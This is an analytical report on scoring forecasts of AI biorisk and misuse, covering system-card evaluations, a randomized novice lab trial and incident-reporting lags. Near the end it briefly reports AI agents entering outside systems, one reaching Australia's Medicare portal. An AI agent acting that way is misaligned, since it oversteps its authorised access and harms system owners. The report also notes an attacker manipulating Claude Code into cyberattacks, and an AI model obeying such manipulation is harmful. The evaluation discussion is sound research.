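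Other estimates of this kind have the same problem. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% under two conditions. The first is that AI systems raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The second is that a study of how an attack might be carried out also finds significant effects. The estimate draws on historical cases and expert judgment. Reviewers gave similar median ranges, and all the figures are highly uncertain. By the calculation above, it would take about 600 years without such an epidemic to favour 0.1% over 0.6% by 20 to 1.

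These numbers may still be useful for decisions. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the yearly risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, which could justify considerable caution. But a reader deciding whether to trust the 1.5% needs evidence other than whether the epidemic happens, such as the reasons behind the estimate or how well the same people do on questions with known answers.

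### A warning with a date

A warning about future models should be easier to score if it has a deadline. On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a US Senate subcommittee about AI and biological weapons and gave a timeframe of two to three years, which ended in July 2026.

In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), Amodei reported that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying the steps in making a biological weapon that require specialised expertise and can't be learned from Google or textbooks. He said the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw "a substantial risk" that they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", with the proviso "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He added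 that this could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

Amodei's written warning is about what models would be able to do. He did not predict an attack, so the absence of one by July 2026 would not count against him. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. This doesn't help score the warning either, because Amodei was worried about people who use AI.

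Amodei's spoken version was less careful. According to the transcript published by Hendrix (2023), he left out the proviso about guardrails and spoke of systems "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, had already told the hearing that a number of the witnesses "put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. He had turned a conditional claim about capability into something close to an unconditional two-year forecast. A scorer would probably mark Blumenthal's version wrong, but would find the written version harder to judge because it is conditional.

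The word "substantial" makes the warning hard to score, since readers could take it to mean 15% or 60%. Amodei also described the findings only at what he called a very coarse level of detail. He had good reason to keep the list of missing pieces private, because it would help people who wanted to build a weapon, but outsiders who haven't seen it can't check whether later models filled in every item.

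His extrapolation also covered a very wide range. He measured the power of AI systems roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of algorithms. He said the number of chips grew two- to fivefold a year, their speed doubled every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms doubled every year. Together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or from 32 times over two years to 8,000 times over three. Even if one of those figures was right, it would not show which laboratory steps a model could explain.

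### What the 2026 system cards show

When developers release a model, they publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards. The card OpenAI published with GPT-Rosalind-6 is among the most relevant to Amodei's warning. It came out in October, however, and his deadline was July, so a strong result in the card does not prove that a model could have achieved it in time.

Infobae reports that OpenAI rated the model "High" for biological and chemical capability, one level below "Critical". After results were adjusted for refusals, the model passed the High mark in three of four evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology, among others. OpenAI cautions that these tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the model's ability to cause biological harm.

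The adjustment for refusals is directly relevant to Amodei's proviso. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer requests. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer, to estimate what the model might know, including answers its safety training leads it to withhold. That score was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability.

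A model can therefore fall on either side of a threshold depending on whether evaluators take its guardrails into account. Amodei's forecast was about models without adequate guardrails. Developers can approximate that condition in a test by switching safeguards off or by assuming the model knows the answers it refuses to give, so his claim about capability is easier to test than a claim about attacks. Nobody can rerun a year of public use with the safeguards removed.

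Small differences in how people run a test matter too. On the same day, OpenAI corrected Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original run had allowed web search and the comparison models had not had it. If someone had set a threshold of 60% in advance, the correction would have moved Astra's score from above it to below it.

Other cards are less conclusive. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's summary for the model "cannot rule out various thresholds", which leaves open whether the model has reached X. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's model can carry out on its own. This comes closer to testing for "all the missing pieces" than a knowledge test does, but the laboratory was simulated and the organisms were harmless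 stand-ins.

Independent researchers also disagreed about the models of the period. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative. Six months later, in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) disputed claims that current models posed minimal risk. They thought it might already be too late for better benchmarks to make a meaningful difference.

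The 2026 cards fit a modest reading of Amodei's warning well. Without their safeguards, leading models now pass several of the tests that a developer itself treats as signs of high biological capability, and they reached that point roughly when he expected. The cards do not establish the stronger reading, that a model can supply everything an untrained person lacks. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices, but it used models from the start of the period he forecast, and newer ones may do better. The literal claim should therefore be scored as unresolved.

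With open-weight models, Amodei's proviso offers little protection because anyone who has the weights can remove the guardrails. He told the senators that bad actors could repurpose such models if powerful enough ones became available. If open-weight models still lag closed ones by six months to a year and a half, as estimated in 2024, one should match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between March 2027 and March 2028. Anyone could check this by running the same tests on both models and counting refusals the same way.

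## A laboratory trial whose result was forecast in advance

A test score measures what questions a model can answer, which may be very different from what a person can do with its help. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and synthetic biology, directly measured what people could do. It put novices in a laboratory, gave half of them access to language models, and counted how many completed a set of tasks. Before the results were in, 77 people predicted them. Few people who forecast what AI models enable have had such a clear result to check their predictions against.

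### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

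Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The researchers gave them five goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the goals were core tasks, which together model the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and use human cells to produce a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The main measure, which the researchers registered publicly before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

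### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This gap is too small to show that the models hurt performance. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

The first rate divided by the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, and calculated afterwards that with so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

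Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a success rate for each task, which this table converts into numbers of people.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 8 | 5 |

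The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models as without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance. The result suggests that the models probably helped a little, but they may not have helped at all.

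### What the forecasters predicted

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The figures in brackets are the number of people each median forecast would represent in a trial of this size.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% (6 people) | 16% (12 people) |
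| Virologists | 30% (23 people) | 40% (31 people) |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% (9 people) | 27% (21 people) |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups of forecasters overestimated both success rates. The superforecasters overestimated by about 1 percentage point for the internet group and 11 for the group with models, and the virologists by 23 and 35. The trial's designers did no better than the median forecaster. They assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when calculating how many participants they needed.

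Some of the gap between forecast and result could be chance. If 12% of novices with only the internet would succeed, five or fewer successes among 76 would happen about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against that forecast. But if 27% of novices with models would succeed, the chance of four or fewer among 77 is about one in a million. Even under the superforecasters' 16%, it is about one in 280. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with a model's help. They may have been less wrong about the ratio between the two groups' success rates, since their forecast of 2.25 (27% divided by 12%) lies within the trial's interval.

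Parry and colleagues are cautious about concluding that forecasting skill beats laboratory expertise, and the group comparison is noisy. In their tests for differences between the groups, the result closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the trial group with models, at p = 0.065. When they repeatedly resampled their respondents, the three groups of forecasters kept the same order more than 75% of the time, so the order could still be due to chance. All 77 people were also forecasting the same trial, so their errors are not independent. Anyone inclined to give low numbers will do well when the result is low, and one trial can't show whether they would also do well when it is high.

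### Why the forecasts could be scored

These were forecasts of percentages, so the Brier score for yes-or-no events does not apply directly. Comparing them with the result was still simple because of how Active Site had built the trial.

The control group showed what happens without access to the models. In the notation introduced earlier, the forecasters were estimating P(Y | do(X)), the chance that a novice succeeds if given access to models. The trial assigned access at random, so any difference between the groups beyond chance would have to come from the access itself. People who study real releases almost never have a randomly assigned control group.

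The researchers had also fixed the measure in advance, and their choice mattered. The group with models did better at growing cells by 14 percentage points. That difference was just short of the usual standard of significance among all 153 participants (p = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions (p = 0.025). Someone free to choose the measure after the trial could have reported either that models help novices or that they don't, much as a critic today can choose a rule for grading the GPT-2 warnings.

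The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its staff could not easily favour either group. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, and the scientists who judged them did not know which participants had used a model. The judges worked for the trial, and one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the funders had no authority over the design, and blinding is a good substitute for an outside judge when judging means checking whether a sample meets a numerical standard.

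### From the laboratory to an outbreak

A trial like this can stand in for observing the consequences of a release, but only for the part it covers. This one was easier than a real attempt in some respects, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. However, they had no wish to hurt anyone, and a determined person might spend far longer than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better than people who had four hours of training.

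The trial also compared participants who had access to models with participants who had none. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights of one more model needs to know how much risk that model adds, so the control group would need access to the models that are already available.

Parry and colleagues tried to bridge the gap by asking forecasters for their judgment. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's result and again estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

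The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. If 25% of the group with models succeeded and 5% of the internet group did, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. These medians lie close to a straight line, with each extra 10 points of success adding a little over 0.2 points of risk. Extending the line to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. The medians come from many people with different views, so this is only a rough reading, but it suggests that the forecasters think most of today's risk has little to do with what novices can do in a laboratory. That would explain why a surprising result changed their estimates so little. Their definition of an outbreak included laboratory leaks, which don't require a novice.

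In the earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts raised their estimate of the risk fivefold if models matched a top virology team on a written test. The second panel raised its estimate only a little more than twofold for a fivefold gain in a real laboratory, though such a gain seems much stronger evidence of danger. Telling a 0.3% risk from a 0.7% risk by counting years without an outbreak would take even longer than telling 0.3% from 1.5%. The trial showed which forecasts of its result were accurate, but how much that result raises the risk of an outbreak is still a judgment.

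### The forecasts still open

After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial. Their median for the group with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. That range shows how closely they agreed, but the result could fall well outside it. With 77 participants, it would be within the range only if exactly five succeeded. If the true rate were exactly 7%, between two and ten would succeed in about 96% of repeats. It would therefore be hard to distinguish 7% from 11% with a trial of the same size, but easy to detect an error as large as most forecasters made in 2025.

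There is already reason to suspect that 7% is too low. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 before assembling them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped the rest. The laboratory notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used the right pieces with a workable method. The 12 who finished are 41% of those 29, so the manual part may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. Some of the 29 were probably also more capable than the other participants, so 41% may overstate how well novices as a whole would do.

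Rodriguez and colleagues traced much of the trouble to wrong advice from the models, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This changes the explanation of the 2025 result but not anyone's score for forecasting it.

Newer studies provide only indirect evidence about the open forecasts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of novices working at computers, 10 people without a science background answered written questions and 47 with a science background did programming tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review relies on Active Site's trial for its evidence on novices in a laboratory, and calls that evidence mixed. A forecast of "large uplift" could therefore be right about computer tasks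 and wrong about laboratory work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a label for such studies partly because the word does not specify what quantity a study estimates.

A computer security trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute found a pattern similar to the one in the laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 157 participants were given access to AI models. The effect on completing a whole attack was mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training. Novices gained most on the opening steps, as they had in the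 laboratory. The two trials did not test quite the same thing, however, because half of the participants with AI met refusals, which Active Site had mostly avoided by switching off the filters.

Developers can also run trials before a release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial of a model that its developer had not yet released. The trial had 527 usable red teams (testers who play the attacker) across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It compared the model with internet access, so measuring the marginal risk over existing models would require a further comparison.

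Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, but the 2026 forecast is conditional on a repeat that year, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. If nobody runs one in time, the 7% forecast will never be scored. Such trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies launched four leading models while it was running. He proposes about two trials a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. He adds that this works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which nobody can do for a model whose weights are already public.

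## Misuse records: what goes unreported and what arrives late

In the laboratory trial, the researchers knew who had access to a model and checked every sample. Nobody has a comparable list of the people who misuse a released model, so anyone scoring a forecast about misuse has to work from public records, such as news reports, developers' own accounts and crime statistics. These records omit most cases, and many of those they include appear months late.

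### From an incident to a public record

Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write messages that trick people out of their savings. Before the case can count towards a forecast about that model, someone has to notice the fraud, recognise that AI helped, find out which model the criminal used, and publish the finding. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar hurdles for incident databases, and adds that a record of the harm has to survive and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

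In this invented example, criminals use a model in 1,000 frauds in a year.

| Step | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The fraud happens | | 1,000 |
| Someone notices it | 40% | 400 |
| Someone recognises that AI helped | 30% | 120 |
| Someone traces it to the model | 20% | 24 |
| Someone publishes the finding | 50% | 12 |

Suppose criminals commit another 1,000 frauds the next year, but police have become better at spotting machine-written text and recognise AI's part in 60% of the frauds they know about. The record then gains 24 cases instead of 12. A newspaper could accurately report that known cases had doubled, although misuse had not changed. Smaller improvements can together have the same effect: if all four rates rise by a fifth, to 48%, 36%, 24% and 60%, the count reaches 25. Misuse could also double while the count stays at 12, for example if criminals switched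 to tools that are half as easy to trace.

The wording of a forecast affects how many of these steps matter. Scoring a forecast about AI-assisted fraud in general does not require identifying the model, so 60 cases would count in the first year instead of 12.

An empty record is weak evidence that nothing happened. At the first year's rates, each fraud has a 1.2% chance of becoming a public case, so if criminals had used the model in 50 frauds, there would be a 55% chance that none was on record. This is one reason OpenAI's 2019 statement that it had seen "no strong evidence" of GPT-2 misuse settled so little.

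Counts also rise when more people use a technology. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, so this count depends much less on journalists. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation based partly on one company's announcements. Fraud and hacking have no equivalent of miles driven, because attackers don't report their attempts.

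### What each source covers

Four kinds of record supply most of the public evidence on misuse.

| Source | How a case gets in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | A journalist writes about it, and a volunteer or a program picks up the article | Cases that no journalist covers |
| Developers' threat reports | A developer finds it on its own service and decides to publish it | Downloaded models, other companies' services, and users who escape detection |
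| Hotline counts of abuse imagery | Someone reports an image or an analyst finds it | Images that people share privately, and usually the name of the model |
| Crime statistics | A victim complains to the authorities | Victims who don't complain, and uses of AI that the victim did not notice |

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents that editors compile from submissions, mostly news articles. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026. Its 5,866 submissions included 4,932 from 123 named contributors, so the count depends partly on how much a small group of people reads. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news reports. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

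The OECD monitor probably counts many events more than once. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or an analysis that appears months after an event can become a separate entry. It also includes articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend articles, three cases remained.

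Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the two databases with a third, screened the OECD entries for actual harm, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor alone. They compared these incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

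Despite the duplicates, the databases are far more likely to undercount harm than to overcount it. Mengesha and colleagues used figures that OpenAI had published to estimate that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, chatbots responded badly to users who talked about self-harm. This estimate applies one company's rates to all chatbots, and a bad reply is much less serious than the deaths and injuries that reach the news. The bad replies are also malfunctions, not misuse, but misuse goes unrecorded for many of the same reasons.

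Journalists' interests also affect which cases enter a database. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that act deceptively, notes that news stories favour novel, emotive or deadly incidents, so technical ones tend to be missing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurance, identifies two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI increases reporting, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper treats underreporting as probably much the larger bias.

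News reports sometimes draw on incident databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Counting the article and the blog post as separate evidence would count the same claim twice.

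Developers publish threat reports describing people they have caught misusing their hosted models. Anthropic gave Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches, data on 793 such people or groups it had identified between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the median offender had asked for help with about 15 known hacking techniques. These cases avoid the tracing problem because the developer already knows which model the attacker used.

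The number of cases in a threat report depends partly on how hard the company looked for misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that company figures reflect investment in detection and include harms the company prevented. A developer that doubled its investigations team might well publish more cases and look more dangerous than a competitor that publishes none. A threat report can therefore overcount completed harm while missing most attempts.

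Failed attacks are especially hard to find in incident records. In Verizon's 2026 data on large financial firms, about 96% of recorded incidents were breaches, meaning confirmed leaks of data. Mengesha and colleagues think this is because firms deal with failed attacks internally. Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations send Verizon data, and they decline to say whether AI-enabled attacks on large firms have become more harmful. Someone who had forecast fewer breaches at large firms would have scored well for reasons unrelated to AI.

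A hotline can find evidence of misuse without knowing who used a model, because the images themselves are illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. It had assessed just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 40% increase compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. IWF (2026) made the same comparison when it urged the EU to act.

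These figures include only still images. With videos included, the total for 2025 was 8,029 (Henrys, 2026, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*). Comparing 8,029 with 6,310 would wrongly suggest that the pace had risen by only about 57%. A forecast that cites the foundation therefore has to state whether videos count.

One person can generate hundreds of images in a day, so the number of images does not show how many offenders or victims there are. The number may also rise because analysts search more or look in better places, and it may miss images so realistic that analysts take them for photographs. The UK's Report Remove service, which helps children block intimate images of themselves online, provides a partial check. By the time of the foundation's announcement, it had received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked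 or altered images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. That count does not depend on analysts' searches, but it does depend on children knowing about the service and being right about the image.

Crime statistics cover more people but contain little about AI. The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime was the first to include a section on AI. It recorded about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI and involved losses of $632 million. There is no 2024 figure to compare with this, but the crime existed before the FBI added the category. Some of the 4,400 complaints may not involve the use of AI, since a swindler could advertise a fake "AI trading" scheme without using any.

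The number of AI-assisted frauds could also be much higher. About 62,000 of the investment complaints in 2025 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Mengesha and colleagues also cite surveys suggesting that only about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to the government or a Better Business Bureau (a private body that handles complaints about businesses). Multiplying the 62,000 by 20 to allow for this gives about 1.24 million victims, about 280 times the 4,400 who mentioned AI.

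The higher figure probably includes many frauds that involved no AI. The surveys also date from 2005 to 2017, and the average loss in the 2025 investment complaints was nearly $120,000. People who lose that much may be more willing to complain than the typical victim, so 20 may be too high a multiplier. Neither figure shows which model was used, so crime statistics cannot show whether a forecast about a particular release was correct.

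### Why downloaded weights leave no usage logs

The developer of a hosted model can log the account, time, request and answer for each use, and later search these logs for signs of fraud or hacking. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own computer, the requests stay on that machine, so the developer receives no log, though the user may keep one. If the user rents access to the model from another company, that company may have logs, but an investigator would have to know which company to ask.

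Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this makes it hard for researchers to learn how far open-weight models have spread and what people do with them. They report that the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models gets more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but download counts don't show how widely a model is used or for what. One organisation may download the same file many times, and a single download can serve thousands of users or none.

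Investigators can sometimes use the output itself to trace misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, describe watermarks and other marks that help trace AI-generated content, but add that people can remove or forge them. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The record therefore clearly includes misuse of open-weight models, at least where the product is illegal and circulates online. Investigators have much less evidence to work with when the output is a persuasive phishing email.

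Differences in traceability bias comparisons between hosted and open-weight releases. Suppose criminals use a hosted model and an open-weight model in 1,000 frauds each, and the rates in the first table apply to both, except that investigators can trace only 2% of the AI-assisted frauds to the open-weight model instead of 20%. The record will then contain 12 cases for the hosted model and about one for the open-weight model. A forecaster who predicted fewer documented cases from the open-weight release would score well, even though the two releases did equal damage.

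### How late the records are

Cases that do become public often do so long after the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median of 117 days between the start of the harm and the incident's date in a database. The records gave no start date for 865 of the 1,901 incidents they examined most closely, so the lag is unknown for those. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, though a few very late entries can raise a mean considerably.

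A lag this long can distort the scores of forecasts with a deadline. If every incident took exactly 117 days to appear, someone who counted a year's incidents on 31 December would miss everything that began after 5 September, which is nearly a third of the year. People who predicted little misuse would get better scores than they deserved.

Logs can shorten the delay in reporting misuse but do not remove it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into attacking large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies with little human involvement. Anthropic had logs and a team looking for misuse, and it chose to publish, but it said it had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months earlier. A forecasting question on whether anyone would report such an attack by the end of October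 2025 would have resolved as "no", six weeks after Anthropic detected it. The full delay was longer, because the attackers were active before Anthropic noticed them.

In 2026, some developers' own AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, also entered outside systems. One gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, but notice of it came only in September. These cases are not misuse by users, so they should not count towards a forecast of what the public will do with a released model. They are relevant here only because notice can take about three months even when developers hold the logs of their own agents.

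### Correcting for late reports

Statisticians can estimate how many reports are still to come. The method, which they call nowcasting, is common in public health, where cases of a disease reach the authorities days or weeks after infection. If n cases from a recent period are already in the database, and a share F of the cases from such a period has usually arrived by this stage, the estimated final count is

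N = n / F.

Suppose a database holds 24 cases of AI-assisted fraud from last month, and for earlier months it had received only 30% of the eventual cases by this point. The estimated total for last month is 24/0.30 = 80. Someone who compared the 24 with a complete count of 60 from an earlier month would think fraud had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a third.

Learning F requires knowing both when each case happened and when it entered the database. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) uses weekly copies of a database of armed conflicts, saved between June 2024 and June 2025, to identify the week in which each event first appeared. Anyone could save copies of an AI incident database in the same way, but they would need to start well before the forecast's deadline.

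The estimate of 80 is rough. If the true share were 20%, the estimate would be 120, and if it were 40%, it would be 60. Even if the share is exactly 30%, the count varies by chance. With 80 eventual cases, the database would already hold between 16 and 32 of them about 95% of the time, which would give estimates from 53 to 107. The share can also change. If a new law or more diligent volunteers speed up reporting, the 24 cases may already be most of the total, and dividing by 0.30 would then produce a false increase.

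Abraham and colleagues applied this kind of correction to deepfake incidents. Within four months, 97.7% of the cases had been recorded, but for the latest month they had to multiply the count by up to five. Waiting four months after a deadline would solve most of the problem of late reports for deepfakes, though probably not for self-driving cars. They also adjusted for use and media attention, but concluded that statistical models of incident data were still inadequate on their own for judging risk, and recommended that panels of experts interpret the results.

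Correcting for late reports adds only the cases that will eventually reach the database. In the invented example at the start, 988 of the 1,000 frauds never do, so dividing by F still leaves them out of the estimate.

### What the law requires developers to report

Reporting duties could reduce both problems, but the current ones are narrow. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as some hiring software, must report to national authorities. *Scheming in the wild* gives the deadlines as 2 to 15 days. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft code of practice for general-purpose models, in which signatories promise to describe the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse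 the root cause.

An EU amendment in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires incident reports from a few developers of the largest models. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the events it covers as catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically.

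These laws may be of little help in scoring forecasts, because none of them requires authorities to publish individual reports. A regulator could know by the deadline that a forecast had come true while the public record still indicated otherwise. Most misuse would also fall below the laws' thresholds. For example, using a model to defraud 200 people would not count as a catastrophe under the California law, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

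Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from reporting incidents. The EU relaxes some rules for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk, and California's rules cover models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of how developers distribute them. But without usage logs, a developer may learn of an incident only when a victim, a journalist or the police report it. Many smaller models fall outside these duties, probably including the image generators that offenders modify and run at home.

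## Claims of benefit and the data that could test them

Benefits are hard to count for some of the same reasons as misuse. When people run downloaded weights on their own computers, the developer does not see the frauds they commit or the useful work they do. Benefits also leave fewer records, because people report some frauds to the police but not missed benefits, and no law requires anyone to report the benefits they receive.

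*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out five benefits of publishing weights. Users can decide what a model should and shouldn't do, instead of leaving this to the developer. Companies can adapt a model to new uses without sharing private data, which should help innovation. Scientists can study a model directly and repeat each other's experiments. Outsiders can inspect it for faults. More companies can compete, because they can build on a model without training one first.

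Kapoor and colleagues gave caveats to these benefits. Developers of open models get less feedback from users, which makes the models harder to improve. Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to learn whether a model amplifies biases in that data. Competition among companies that build on models is unlikely to reduce a few suppliers' control over chips and computing.

The paper calls the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented". Its authors' summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), attributes the disagreement over openness to "a lack of precision in claims about its societal impact".

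### What the claims leave out

Many claims are still imprecise. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, urges policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The table compares two of its claims with one from Meta's *New research*, a message Meta paid to place on Axios.

| Claim | Who benefits | How much | By when | Compared with what |
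|---|---|---|---|---|
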